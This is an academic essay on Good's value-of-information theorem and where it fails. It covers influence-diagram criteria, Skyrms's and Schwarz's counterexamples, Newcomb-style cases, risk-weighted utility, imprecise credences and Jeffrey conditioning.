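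High school passes this test because the path from it through education and the actual grade to accuracy is open. Gender fails because its only arrow leads to the decision. Race also fails, because its path to the grade runs through high school, which the model already observes. Race could become valuable if the designers stopped the model from observing high school. A fact can affect what the agent does even when observing it is worth nothing, as race can here by influencing the model's predictions through high school.

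Researchers already knew that a fact with no open path is worthless. Everitt and colleagues gave what they describe as the first correct proof of the converse, that if there is an open path, some choice of probabilities and utilities makes the fact valuable. In the simplest construction, the fact is a coin flip, and the agent gets a utility of 1 if its decision matches the coin and 0 otherwise. Its expected utility is 1 if it sees the coin and 0.5 if it does not.

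Paths on which arrows meet head to head need a different construction, in which two observations are informative only when combined. Suppose two fair coins are flipped, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for correctly naming the second. It can observe whether the coins match, and it may also see the first coin. Neither observation alone helps it guess the second coin, but together they determine it. Seeing the first coin is therefore worth 0.5 to an agent that knows whether the coins match, and 0 to one that doesn't.

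The graphical criterion shows only that a fact could be valuable. The driller's 60% and 80% tests have the same diagram, with arrows from oil to the test result and from both oil and drilling to her utility. Both tests therefore meet the criterion, although the 60% test is worth nothing to her. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method cannot compare the strength of different incentives and that its users must know the causal relationships.

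*A Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Soluble Influence Diagrams* (van Merwijk, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends the test to agents that make several decisions. The result requires that the agent can always find the best rule for a later decision without knowing what rules it followed earlier. An agent that remembers everything it has observed and done meets this condition. The test removes useless observation arrows one at a time, because removing one can make another useless. An observation of a fact about the world can have positive value exactly when its arrow remains at the end.

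Agents that forget are harder to analyse, because they may need to leave themselves messages. *Toward a Complete Criterion for Value of Information in Insoluble Decision Problems* (Carey, Lee and Evans, 2024) describes an agent that sees a coin, acts, and then acts again without seeing the coin. It gets 1 if its second act matches the coin. Seeing its first act when it chooses the second is worth 0.5, because it can use the first act to record how the coin landed. The paper proves that one condition in an existing test for such agents is necessary over a wide class of diagrams, but leaves open whether the whole test identifies every observation that must be worthless.

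## What free means, and how learning can change the outcome

The results so far assume that information is free, which means three things here. Getting the information takes no money, effort or time. Observing doesn't change the states or the available acts. Knowing the result doesn't change how good the outcomes are. The first requirement is the easiest to relax, because the agent can subtract the money, effort or time from the value of the information. The other two can fail even when the first holds.

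Delay can matter because it postpones a payoff or because it removes one of the available acts. If the geologist's test takes a year, the driller has to wait a year for her oil. If her rights to the plot run out before the result arrives, she can no longer drill at all.

### Skyrms's two conditions

Skyrms gives two formal conditions that are together enough for the theorem to hold. He uses a version of expected utility in which the act and the state may fix only the chances of various consequences. For example, the driller might drill on a plot with oil and still miss it. For any consequence C, act A, state K and result e, he requires:

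(I) U(C & A & K & e) = U(C & A & K)

(II) P(C | A & K & e) = P(C | A & K)

Condition (I) means that a consequence is as good with the result as without it. A fee would break this condition, because striking oil after paying 5 units for a test is worth 65 rather than 70. Condition (II) means that once the act and the state are fixed, the result does not change the probabilities of the consequences. The agent may learn from the result which state it is in, but the result must not change what an act would do in that state.

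Skyrms uses an Abbott and Costello film to illustrate the effect of observing. Costello has to keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When Abbott then asks whether he is sure it is dry, Costello says yes, because he lit it a little while ago to make sure. Condition (II) fails here because, if the state is that the match started out dry, striking it would very probably have produced a flame without the test but certainly won't after it.

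When information isn't free, the theorem no longer guarantees that looking is worthwhile, but a test that does some damage may still be worth doing. Suppose the geologist's test requires boring a hole that lets gas escape, so that less oil comes up afterwards. If this lowers the utility of striking oil from 70 to 60, testing first has an expected utility of (0.32 × 60) − (0.12 × 30) = 15.6, which is better than the 10 she expects from drilling now. She should skip the test only if the damage would bring the utility of striking oil below 42.5.

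Knowledge itself can also do harm. In *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?*, Bradley and Steele (2016) mention a friend who offers to reveal the details of one's surprise party. The guests and the food stay the same, but the party is worth less to someone who knows about it, so condition (I) fails. One way to tell this kind of case from the match is to ask whether the loss would remain if the agent never heard the result. Costello's match would be burnt even if he had shut his eyes, whereas the party would still be a surprise if the friend told someone else.

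### When other people learn the answer too

Information can also change what other people are willing to do. Suppose that either Ann or Ben, with equal chances, will get 100 units of money and the other will get nothing. Each person's utility is the square root of the money they have, so both are averse to risk. If they sign an agreement beforehand to split the money equally, each is sure of 50, which has a utility of about 7.07. If someone announces who will get the money before they sign, the winner has no reason to share. Before the announcement, each therefore has an expected utility of only (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5.

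A sure 25 units of money would also have a utility of 5, so each of them would give up as much as half of their 50 to prevent the announcement. In *The Private and Social Value of Information* (1971), the economist Jack Hirshleifer described this effect for whole markets, arguing that risk-averse traders would pay a knowledgeable outsider not to reveal the state before trading opened. An announcement made after Ann and Ben have signed does them no harm, and Hirshleifer thought it more realistic that people would already have made their trades. He also noted that when people produce goods as well as exchange them, public information has a benefit to weigh against the lost insurance, because it directs investment to where it will be profitable.

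*The Two Faces of Information* (Gaballo and Ordoñez, 2021) models an economy without formal insurance contracts, in which public information has two effects. It helps people protect themselves against shocks, but makes it harder for them to spread risk by trading. When trading is the better protection, the information is socially undesirable even if it is precise and costs nothing.

Ann loses because Ben knows she has looked, not because of what she learns. If she found out in secret, she would keep the 100 units when she was going to have them and sign the agreement when she wasn't. Ben would suspect nothing and sign too, so her expected utility would rise from 7.07 to about 8.54. But if Ben knew that she had looked, he would infer from her willingness to sign that she was going to have nothing, and he would refuse. Her expected utility would then be only 5. Looking openly therefore removes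 one of her options, an agreement that Ben will accept.

Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, makes a general argument of this kind about games. In some examples, a better-informed player does worse in equilibrium, where no player can gain by changing strategy alone. These examples compare the equilibria of two different games. Neyman argues that the two situations should instead be parts of one larger game. He proves that if only one player's information improves in that larger game, that player is never worse off in equilibrium.

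### Schwarz's four counterexamples

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks the theorem, as usually stated, is plainly false. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* (Schwarz 2021) describes four cases in which an agent should refuse to look, even though it would conditionalize on what it learned and then maximize expected utility.

In Crime Novel, a reader chooses between a crime novel and a biography, and can first read a summary that names the novel's villain. Suppose the novel is worth 10 to her if she doesn't know the villain and 4 if she does, and the biography is worth 6. If she chooses without the summary, she picks the novel and gets 10, but if she reads it first, she picks the biography and gets 6. Reading the summary therefore causes a hidden loss of 4, of the same kind as in the spoiled party example.

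Schwarz uses the case to show that the harm from learning is easy to miss in the formal model. If the result e is only that the butler did it, conditions (I) and (II) seem to hold, because the novel is just as enjoyable whoever the villain is. But knowing this spoils the novel for the reader, so the result must include the fact that she has learned it. The possible results then no longer form a partition of all the possibilities, because none of them is true if she never reads the summary. Schwarz points out that the same is true in every realistic case, since an agent that looks also learns that it has looked. Usually this extra fact is irrelevant to the decision, and the model can leave it out.

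In his next case, Rain, the extra fact matters. An agent has to take either a black box or a white box, and can first look out of the window to see whether it is raining. If a reliable predictor expected her to look, the black box contains $1 and the white box is empty. If the predictor expected her not to look, the white box contains $2 and the black box is empty. She gives each prediction a credence of 0.5 and follows causal decision theory, which values an act by what it would bring about and ignores what choosing it is evidence for.

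If she doesn't look, she takes the white box, which she now expects to contain $1. If she looks, she becomes confident that the predictor expected this, so she takes the black box, which she now values at only $0.50. She therefore prefers not to look.

Looking has no hidden cost in Rain, since it does not move any money and each box pays the same in each state whether she looks or not. But if looking counts as an act, the case violates the assumption that her credence in a state does not depend on which act she is considering. Her credence that the money is in the black box is 0.5 now, but will be close to 1 after she looks, whatever the weather. Ramsey's proof requires her possible later credences to average out to her present one, and here they do not.

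*Symptomatic Acts and the Value of Evidence in Causal Decision Theory* (Maher, 1990) had already shown that causal decision theory can advise against a free observation when the act of observing is evidence about the state. It also showed that the theory never advises this if the agent can control its future choices. In Rain, an agent that could commit to taking the white box after looking would expect $1 whether or not it looked, so it would have no reason to avoid the window.

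*The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz, 2023) proposes adding a further test. An act is ratifiable if no alternative looks better when the agent supposes she has decided on it. If the agent in Rain supposes she has decided to look, she expects to find $1 in the black box and would not rather have skipped the window. The paper proves that looking at free evidence always passes this test under several assumptions, including that the final choice is not itself evidence about the state. Under those assumptions, a rule that forbids only unratifiable acts never forbids looking.

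That assumption fails in Schwarz's third case, Middle Knowledge. A psychologist has worked out which of two boxes the agent would take if she had no evidence favouring either, and has put $1 in that box and nothing in the other. Someone who saw this slips her a note about which box has the money, and she is 90% confident that the note is right. She is sure to get the dollar if she leaves the note unread, but if she reads it she will follow it, and her expected payoff will be $0.90.

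The theorem's inequality still holds here. Before she settles on a box, her credence that each box holds the dollar is 0.5, so each has an expected value of $0.50, compared with $0.90 for reading the note. But she expects $1 from choosing now, because whichever box she takes will be the one with the money. The right side of the inequality measures the value of choosing now only if her choice is not evidence about the state. Reading the note costs her nothing directly, but it lowers her chance of picking the box with the money from 100% to 90%.

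The last case, Newcomb Revelation, is a variant of Newcomb's problem, and Skyrms had used a version of it earlier. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a reliable predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. The agent can look inside the opaque box before choosing, and the predictor has taken this offer into account. She follows evidential decision theory, which values an act by how good the outcome is likely to be given that she performs it. She knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. Looking is therefore strong evidence that the opaque box is empty, so she declines to look.

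Schwarz uses this case to find a flaw in Good's formula for the value of looking. Suppose the agent is almost certain that she will decline the offer and take only the opaque box. Her credence that the box is full is then close to 1, so Good's formula gives looking a value of nearly $1,001,000. This is wrong, because her credence would fall if she decided to look. As in Rain, looking is evidence about the state, and the outcomes themselves include no hidden penalty.

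Schwarz suggests replacing Good's assumptions with two others. First, the probabilities of the possible results must not depend on whether the agent looks or which act it chooses. Second, if e is true, choosing a given act must give the agent the same chance of reaching any given level of utility whether or not it has found out e. The second requirement addresses the same issues as Skyrms's conditions, and it fails in Crime Novel. Schwarz says the first fails in Rain, but looking has no effect on the weather, so this is true only if the results include the fact that the agent looked. The two requirements are not quite enough, because the proof needs a further assumption that fails in Middle Knowledge.

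The four cases refute the simpler claim that an agent should always look when looking is free, but they don't refute the theorem when all its assumptions hold.

### Costs in disguise

The standard reply to apparent exceptions is that the information was not free. Bradley and Steele say this about the spoiled novel and the surprise party, where knowledge changes the utility of the outcomes, so learning is not free if it is modeled properly. A reader of Schwarz's post made a similar reply by redescribing the acts. Discovering the villain by reading the novel is a different act from reading it when one already knows who the villain is, and the summary makes the first act impossible.

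This reply is right about the novel, but it can be overused. Whenever an agent refuses information, a defender of the theorem could say that the agent must dislike knowing, and assign to knowledge whatever disutility would explain the refusal. If the refusal is the only evidence for this disutility, no behaviour could count against the theorem. The theorem would then make no testable claim about what agents do, although its mathematics would still be correct.

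One way to avoid this is to identify the cost without relying on the refusal, by holding the later act fixed. Someone who will read the crime novel in any case would still rather not know the villain, so the knowledge has a cost of its own. But if someone will take the white box in any case, she has no reason to care whether she looks out of the window first. Rain is therefore an exception to the simple claim, and calling it a hidden cost would obscure the assumption that fails.

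The same check shows that the theorem has content once its assumptions are fixed. Bradley and Steele keep the utility of every outcome independent of what the agent learns, apart from a small charge for not learning. They find that an agent whose credences are ranges rather than exact numbers may still pay that charge, depending on its decision rule. This conflicts with the theorem's conclusion because the agent lacks the exact credences the theorem assumes, not because it has a hidden dislike of knowledge.

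### The agent who never acts

Even information that is free in all three ways can be harmful if the agent never stops gathering it. Skyrms imagines an agent that can always get another free observation and can put off its decision for any finite time. By the theorem, observing once more and then deciding is at every point at least as good as deciding now, but an agent that chooses to observe every time never acts.

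For example, suppose the driller can have as many free 80% tests as she likes, with errors that are independent given the state of the plot. Deciding after two tests is worth 20.4 to her, as before. Deciding after three is worth about 23.2, and after ten about 27.2. The value approaches the 28 she would expect with a perfect test, but no finite number of tests reaches it. But if she never stops testing, she never drills and gets 0. However many tests she plans to run, some larger number would be better, so she has no best stopping point.

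Each of these comparisons is correct, but each assumes that a decision follows the observation. Skyrms says concluding from them that the agent should always take the next free observation is a kind of fallacy of composition. That policy has to be compared as a whole with choosing now, and the theorem does not apply to it because an agent who follows it never decides. If the driller could complete infinitely many free tests in a finite time and then decide, a version of the theorem that Skyrms proves would apply.

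The problem can also arise when the only new information comes from the agent's own deliberation. In another of Skyrms's examples, a demon who is good at predicting the agent has put $1,000 in box A if she expects it to choose box B, or $1,100 in box B if she expects it to choose A. As the agent leans towards B, it becomes more confident that the money is in A, and as it leans towards A, it becomes more confident that the money is in B. If it keeps taking this into account, it may never settle on either box.

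Skyrms concludes that when an agent evaluates a way of deliberating, it should take into account the loss it would suffer if it never decided. This loss is the difference between what the agent would expect from choosing now and what it gets if it makes no choice. The agent can avoid the loss by setting a time limit and choosing in advance what it will do if it is still undecided when time runs out.

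## Rules of choice under which the theorem holds or fails

Good's proof assumes that the agent has one exact credence in each state, uses the same credences to evaluate every act, and picks the act with the highest expected utility. Rival theories of choice change some of these rules. Under several of them, an agent will sometimes refuse free information even though it conditionalizes correctly and loses nothing by knowing the result.

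### When an act is evidence about the state

Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent performs the act, so the weights can differ between acts, though often they don't. The driller's decision to drill is not evidence about whether there is oil, so evidential theory recommends the same choice as Savage's theory, and the theorem holds for her.

In Newcomb's problem the weights differ, because the agent's choice is evidence about whether the predictor put $1,000,000 in the opaque box. Suppose that the predictor is right 90% of the time, whatever the agent chooses, and that one dollar is worth one unit of utility.

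| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Probability of full, given the act | Evidential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | 1,000,000 | 0 | 0.9 | 900,000 |
| Take both boxes | 1,001,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 101,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential agent that can't see inside the opaque box takes only that box. If it looks first, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. In the version Skyrms describes, the predictor is just as accurate about people who are offered a look, so the agent expects 101,000 if it looks and 900,000 if it doesn't. It therefore declines, and would pay up to 799,000 to avoid looking.

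Good's proof calculates an act's present value as the average of its values after each possible result, weighted by probabilities that are the same for every act. Here the result "full" has a probability of 0.9 if the agent takes only the opaque box and 0.1 if the agent takes both. Taking only the opaque box can therefore be the better act now but the worse act after either result, which the sure-thing principle rules out.

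Relabelling the states doesn't make the theorem hold for evidential decision theory. Schwarz observes in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* that the theory also fits Savage's framework in Newcomb's problem if the states are "the prediction is accurate" and "the prediction is inaccurate". The agent's credence in an accurate prediction is then 0.9 whichever act it considers, as Savage requires. But this independence fails once the agent looks in the box, because if the box is full, the prediction was accurate only if the agent goes on to take one box.

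Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential theory, and Ellery Eells explored a different defence, in which the agent must also take into account that it is about to perform a given act. An agent about to take one box might then stop treating its choice as evidence and take both. Skyrms doubted that the extra information would have this effect. He also pointed out that taking it into account is itself a use of free information, which evidential theory may advise against for the same reason it advises against looking in the box.

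### Why causal decision theory keeps the theorem

Causal decision theory counts only what an act would bring about. In Skyrms's version, the states K are the facts that the agent's choice cannot influence, and the value of an act A is

U(A) = Σₖ P(K) × Σ꜀ P(C | A & K) × U(C & A & K)

where C runs over the possible consequences. The credence P(K) is the same for every act. For a given act and state, the inner sum is a single number, which does the job that U(a, s) did in Good's proof. Skyrms's two conditions, that the result changes neither the utility of a consequence nor its chance given the act and the state, ensure that this number is the same after every result. The proof then goes through as before.

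In Newcomb's problem, a causal agent with credence c that the opaque box is full values that box alone at 1,000,000c and both boxes at 1,000,000c + 1,000. It takes both boxes whether or not it looks first, so looking is worth 0. The proof still assumes that deciding to look is not evidence about the state, which is why Rain can be an exception for a causal agent.

Michael Nielsen's *Only CDT Values Knowledge* (2024) identifies exactly which theories of a certain kind satisfy the theorem. In a suppositional theory, the agent supposes that it performs an act, revises its credences accordingly, and uses the revised credences to average the utilities of the possible worlds, which are complete ways things might turn out. Evidential theory revises by conditioning on the act. Another method, imaging, moves the probability of each world to worlds in which the agent performs the act:

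P_A(w) = Σᵥ P(v) × f(A, v, w)

Here f(A, v, w) is the share of world v's probability that moves to world w. The shares from each world add up to 1, and they don't depend on the agent's credences.

If the agent in Newcomb's problem is equally likely to take one box or both, the two methods give different credences on the supposition that it takes only one.

| World | Present credence | By conditioning | By imaging |
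|---|---|---|---|
| One box, full | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| One box, empty | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Both boxes, full | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes, empty | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

Imaging here keeps the contents of the box fixed and changes only the act, so the credence that the box is full stays at 0.5. Conditioning discards the worlds in which the agent takes both boxes and scales up the credences in the others.

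As Pettigrew states Nielsen's result, the theorem's inequality holds for every set of credences, every decision and every finite partition if and only if the agent learns by conditionalization and supposes by imaging. The "if" direction is fairly easy to prove. Imaging after each result and then averaging over the results gives the same credences as imaging now, so an act's present value is the average of its values after the results, which is all that Good's proof requires. Conversely, under any other suppositional theory, the inequality fails in some decision.

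Nielsen's inequality weights the results by the agent's present credences, not by its credences conditional on looking. For the undecided evidential agent, looking is then worth (0.5 × 1,001,000) + (0.5 × 1,000) = 501,000 rather than 101,000. This is still less than the 900,000 it expects from choosing without looking, so the theorem fails under evidential theory by either calculation.

According to the abstract on PhilPeople, an online directory of philosophers, Nielsen presents the result as a direct argument for causal theory, which is often defended as a way to solve Newcomb's problem. The argument has a gap, because the result requires the shares to exist but not to reflect what causes what. An agent that moved all probability to "one box, full" whenever it supposed taking one box, and to "both boxes, empty" whenever it supposed taking both, would satisfy the inequality while treating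 its choice as if it controlled the prediction. Getting from imaging to causal decision theory therefore requires a separate argument about what the shares should be.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

Another kind of rival theory keeps the agent's credences fixed but does not simply average the utilities. The best-known reason for wanting such a theory is a pair of choices that Maurice Allais published in 1953. A person holds one of 100 lottery tickets. They choose first between a sure million and a gamble, and then, separately, between a smaller and a larger prize. The last column gives each option's value under a theory explained below.

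| | Tickets 1–89 | Ticket 90 | Tickets 91–100 | Risk-weighted utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure million | £1m | £1m | £1m | 1 |
| Gamble | £1m | £0 | £5m | 0.9901 |
| Smaller prize | £0 | £1m | £1m | 0.0121 |
| Larger prize | £0 | £0 | £5m | 0.02 |

Allais claimed that many people prefer the sure million in the first choice and the larger prize in the second, and that these preferences are rational. No expected utility maximizer can have both, because in each choice the two options differ only on tickets 90 to 100, and on those tickets the two choices are identical.

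The philosopher Lara Buchak developed risk-weighted expected utility theory to allow for such preferences. The agent ranks an act's possible outcomes from worst to best. It starts with the utility of the worst, then adds each step up to a better outcome, weighted by a function r of the probability of doing at least that well. With three outcomes, the value is

u₁ + r(p₂) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃) × (u₃ − u₂)

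where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, and p₃ the probability of getting u₃. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², an improvement with a probability of one half gets a weight of only one quarter, so the agent is cautious.

If r(p) = p² and £0, £1m and £5m have utilities of 0, 1 and 2, the gamble is worth 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901, slightly less than the sure million, which is worth 1. Suppose the agent can first learn, for free, whether its ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, both options pay £1m. If it isn't, the gamble has a 10 in 11 chance of paying £5m and is worth 2 × (10/11)², or about 1.65, so the agent will take it. Looking first therefore gives the agent the same payoff on every ticket as choosing the gamble at the outset. The agent prefers not to look, because that plan is worth only 0.9901 and it can have the sure million instead.

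A cautious driller with the same risk function shows that this doesn't require an exotic lottery. Drilling now is worth −30 + (0.4² × 100) = −14 to her, so without a test she would leave the plot alone and get 0. A geologist then offers a free test that is right 75% of the time. A positive result would raise her credence in oil to 2/3, and drilling would then be worth about 14.4, so she would drill. Before the test, however, this plan has a 15% chance of a dry well, a 55% chance of no drilling and a 30% chance of oil. Its risk-weighted value is

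−30 + (0.85² × 30) + (0.3² × 70) ≈ −2.0

She therefore refuses the test. She would accept the original 80% test, though it is worth only 0.4 to her. With these numbers, she refuses any free test that is right between about 65% and 79% of the time. She would never drill on the result of a weaker test, and with a stronger one she would drill few enough dry wells to make the test worth having.

The averaging step fails again. She values her position at 14.4 after a positive result and at 0 after a negative one. Their probability-weighted average is 6.5, but she values the whole plan at −2.0. Buchak's *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) explains such refusals by the risk of misleading evidence, which may outweigh the gains from evidence that does not mislead.

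Ordinary risk aversion does not have this effect. Kelly's gambler, whose utility is the logarithm of his wealth, also dislikes risk, but he weights each utility by its probability, and every informative tip about the coin has value for him. The cautious driller refuses the 75% test because her rule makes an outcome's weight depend on how it ranks among the others. Pettigrew notes that information avoidance also arises in weighted-linear utility theory, another attempt to accommodate Allais's preferences.

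A review of Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* lists three possible responses to Allais: giving up expected utility theory, as Buchak does; calling the preferences irrational; or redescribing the outcomes so that the theory allows the preferences. One might redescribe getting nothing as worse for someone who has turned down a sure million. If it is worse by 10 units, an expected utility maximizer values the gamble at 0.99 and takes the sure million, and would still take it after learning that its ticket is above 89.

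Even then, the agent sometimes avoids information. In the second choice, it prefers the larger prize, which is worth 0.2, to the smaller one, which is worth 0.11. If it learned that its ticket was above 89, the smaller prize would become a sure million, and getting nothing would carry the extra penalty. It would then switch to the smaller prize, so it would rather not know. The theorem still holds, because learning this changes what an outcome is worth, so the information is no longer free.

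### Credences that are ranges

An agent might also lack exact credences. In betting terms, such an agent has different prices for buying and selling a bet. Wheeler, in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, says he would pay up to €10 for a ticket worth €100 if Germany wins the next football World Cup, but would not sell such a ticket for less than €90. His credence that Germany will win is then the range from 0.1 to 0.9.

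The standard example of choice with such credences is an urn that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. It contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball. People prefer a bet on red to one on black, but they prefer a bet on "yellow or black" to one on "yellow or red". In each case they choose the bet whose probability of winning they know.

Γ-maximin is one rule that recommends these choices. The agent works out each act's expected utility for every probability in its range, and picks the act whose lowest value is highest. With a prize worth 1 unit, the bet on "yellow or black" is worth 2/3, whereas the bet on "yellow or red" could be worth as little as 1/3. Suppose the agent can learn whether the ball is yellow before choosing. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, "yellow or black" wins only on black, whose probability could be 0, and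 "yellow or red" wins only on red, whose probability is at least 1/3, so the agent would choose "yellow or red". Looking would therefore leave it with "yellow or red" whatever it learned, which lowers its guaranteed value from 2/3 to 1/3, so it refuses to look.

The information about the yellow ball is at least relevant to the bet. Wheeler's own argument uses an example from Teddy Seidenfeld in which the free information is the result of a fair coin toss that is independent of whether Germany wins a football match. Let F be the proposition that the coin lands heads and Germany wins, or the coin lands tails and Germany doesn't win. The probability of F is therefore exactly 1/2, whatever the probability that Germany wins.

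If the coin lands heads, F is true only if Germany wins, so the agent's credence in F widens from 1/2 to the range from 0.1 to 0.9. If it lands tails, F is true only if Germany doesn't win, and the agent's credence widens to the same range. Statisticians call this dilation. The agent knows in advance that learning the result will make its credence in F less precise.

Suppose the agent must choose between paying €0.50 and taking a bet that gains €1 if F is true and loses €1 if it is false. Before the toss, the bet has an expected value of 0, so an agent that follows Γ-maximin takes it. After either result, the bet's lowest expected value is (0.1 × 1) − (0.9 × 1) = −€0.80, so the agent pays the €0.50. The agent is therefore certain to lose €0.50 if it sees how the coin lands, while its expected loss is 0 if it doesn't look.

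Wheeler uses the case to argue that information can hurt a lone decision-maker, not only players in games against other people. Savage had argued that a lone decision-maker is safe because they can always ignore the information, but an agent that applies Γ-maximin afresh after the toss will not ignore the result.

### What the agent expects to do later

Whether the agent refuses the coin toss therefore depends on how it handles a sequence of choices. A short-sighted agent looks, planning to take the bet, but then changes its mind and pays €0.50. A sophisticated agent predicts that it would change its mind, so it refuses to look. A resolute agent looks and keeps to its plan of taking the bet, so looking costs it nothing.

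Bradley and Steele find that the theorem does not extend to imprecise credences under the plausible decision theories now available. They prefer theories that permit an agent to avoid free evidence over theories that require the agent to avoid it. A key part of their analysis is its treatment of sequential choice, which they consider likely to be controversial.

A rule that permits any act that is best by at least one credence in the range doesn't force the agent to avoid the information, but it doesn't guarantee that looking will be harmless either. After the toss, keeping the bet is better than paying €0.50 if the probability of F is above 0.25, and worse if it is below. The agent's range includes probabilities on both sides of 0.25, so either act is permissible. An agent that expects to keep the bet may look, while one that thinks it might pay the €0.50 may refuse.

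The same distinction applies to the other failures. An evidential agent that could commit itself to taking one box would not mind looking inside, since the predictor would expect it to take one. The cautious driller could accept the 75% test if she could commit herself to leaving the plot alone. In each case, looking adds possible plans and removes none, but the agent refuses to look because it expects to abandon the plan it now thinks best. An expected utility maximizer with fixed, exact credences has no such conflict, because after each result it will prefer the act that its best plan specifies.

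### An objection to the rivals, or a limit on the theorem

Nielsen treats these failures as evidence against the rival theories, using the value of knowledge as a premise. The case is strongest where an agent would pay to remain ignorant. Suppose the agent with Allais's preferences pays a fee worth 0.005 units to avoid learning about its ticket, then takes the sure million. It ends up with 0.995 whatever ticket it holds. If it had looked for free and still taken the sure million, it would have had 1 in every case.

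A defender of risk-weighted utility can answer that this better result was not available to an agent that knew it would switch to the gamble. The agent could reach it only by becoming resolute. But a resolute driller who sees a positive result must leave the plot alone simply because she earlier planned to, even though drilling is now worth 14.4 to her. The objection therefore assumes that a rational agent's later preferences agree with its earlier plans. This holds in expected utility theory, but someone who thinks Allais's preferences are rational has already accepted that later preferences may conflict with earlier plans.

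Using Good's theorem to support the objection would be circular, since its proof assumes the averaging that the rivals reject. The dispute must therefore depend on whether their rules are reasonable for other reasons. Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs have separately argued that only expected utility maximizers are rational, and Briggs adds that risk-weighted maximizers lose a valuable way of simplifying decisions. Buchak rejects these arguments in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*. Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019) argue instead that if Buchak's kind of caution is rational, then avoiding evidence can be commendable even for an agent that cares about the accuracy of its beliefs.

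The theorem applies only to agents that choose in a certain way, so the failures mark its limits even if the agents that choose differently are irrational. Ellsberg's experiments give some reason to think that many people choose differently. But such agents can still want information. The cautious driller still wants an 80% test, and an evidential agent still wants to know about oil. Predicting a refusal requires knowing the agent's rule of choice, whether it can keep to a plan, and the particular decision and information on offer.

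## Uncertain evidence, Jeffrey conditioning and the reflection principle

Good's proof assumes that an agent who makes an observation becomes certain of one of its possible results, but many observations make nothing certain. Richard Jeffrey's standard example is a cloth seen by candlelight. Someone who glimpses it may become fairly confident that it is green while still thinking that it might be blue. She can't conditionalize on "the cloth is green", because she isn't certain that it is. If she also has no words for exactly how it looked, she has no other proposition to conditionalize on.

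The driller would be in this position if the geologist's 80% test turned a strip of cloth green for a positive result and blue for a negative one, and she could see the strip only by candlelight.

### Jeffrey's rule

Jeffrey's solution was a more general rule of updating, now known as Jeffrey conditioning or probability kinematics. The experience changes the agent's credences in the members of some partition E₁, E₂, and so on, without making any of them certain. The agent's new credence in any other proposition H is then

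P_new(H) = Σᵢ P_new(Eᵢ) × P(H | Eᵢ)

Before the glimpse, the driller's credence that the strip is green is 0.44, the probability of a positive result. Suppose the glimpse raises it to 0.7. Her credence in oil is about 0.73 given a green strip and about 0.14 given a blue one, so her new credence in oil is (0.7 × 0.73) + (0.3 × 0.14), or about 0.55. If the glimpse had made her certain that the strip was green, the rule would have given 0.73, the same as conditionalization, which is the special case in which one member of the partition gets a credence of 1.

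Others had similar ideas before Jeffrey. Skyrms found that Ramsey had copied out part of an 1851 article by W. F. Donkin on how to revise the probabilities of rival hypotheses. Donkin held that if new information changes the probabilities of some hypotheses and has no other bearing on the rest, the probabilities of the rest keep the same ratios to one another.

Jeffrey's rule uses the agent's old conditional probabilities, P(H | Eᵢ), so it is correct only if the experience leaves them unchanged, a condition called rigidity. Rigidity holds for the driller if the glimpse affects her opinion about oil only through her opinion about the strip's colour. It fails if she also notices in the same glimpse that the strip is torn and starts to doubt the test. Her credence in oil given a green strip would then fall below 0.73, and the rule would give the wrong answer.

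Conditionalization itself assumes rigidity, and *Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) argues that this can be a mistake. Al and Betty each toss a coin, and an observer learns that at least one landed heads. If she learns this from a sign, her credence that both landed heads should be 1/3, as conditionalization implies. But suppose she sees one coin land heads, can't tell whose it is, and doesn't see the other land. The unseen coin has an even chance of heads, so her credence that both landed heads should be 1/2. She learns the same thing about the two named coins in both cases, but the probability of two heads given that information is different.

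The usual reply is that she learned more in the second case, namely how the information reached her, and that she should conditionalize on that too. Yablo doesn't think this reply is wrong, but he prefers a rule that doesn't require the agent to describe how she learned something. Jeffrey's rule can be defended in a similar way. The driller can use a finer partition that distinguishes a torn green strip from an intact one. With finitely many possibilities, each with a positive probability, some partition is always fine enough for rigidity to hold, because the agent can put every possibility in its own cell. Rigidity is then trivially true and places no limit on how her credences may change.

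### Graves's proof

Graves (1989), in *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics*, proved that the value of information theorem still holds for an agent that updates by Jeffrey's rule. Good's proof sums over the possible results of looking, but a glimpse by candlelight may have no results that the agent can state. Graves therefore treated the agent's possible future credences as the results. The driller may be unable to describe how the strip will look, but she can consider the proposition that her credence in green will end up at 0.7.

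Suppose she thinks that the glimpse is equally likely to leave her with a credence in green of 0.7 or 0.18. The proof, as Skyrms sketches it, starts from a condition he calls M:

P(H | my final credences will be P*) = P*(H)

For example, the driller's present credence in green is 0.7 conditional on her final credence in green being 0.7, which means that she trusts the glimpse.

The second premise is rigidity. Whatever her final credences P* turn out to be, P*(H | green) will equal her present P(H | green), and the same is true for blue. Her final credence in green therefore determines her final credence in everything else that matters here, so "my final credence in green will be 0.7" is a complete description of one possible result. M and rigidity together imply that

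P(H | green, and my final credence in green will be 0.7) = P(H | green)

Given the true colour of the strip, then, her final credence carries no further information about oil. It works like a second, less reliable instrument that measures the strip's colour. Her present credences are structured as if she were about to learn her final credence and conditionalize on it. Good's proof then applies, with the propositions about what her final credence will be as the possible results.

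If her credence in green ends up at 0.7, her credence in oil will be about 0.55, and drilling will be worth about 25.2. If it ends up at 0.18, her credence in oil will be about 0.25, and drilling will be worth about −5.2. Multiplying each figure by its probability of 0.5 gives the entries in Good's table.

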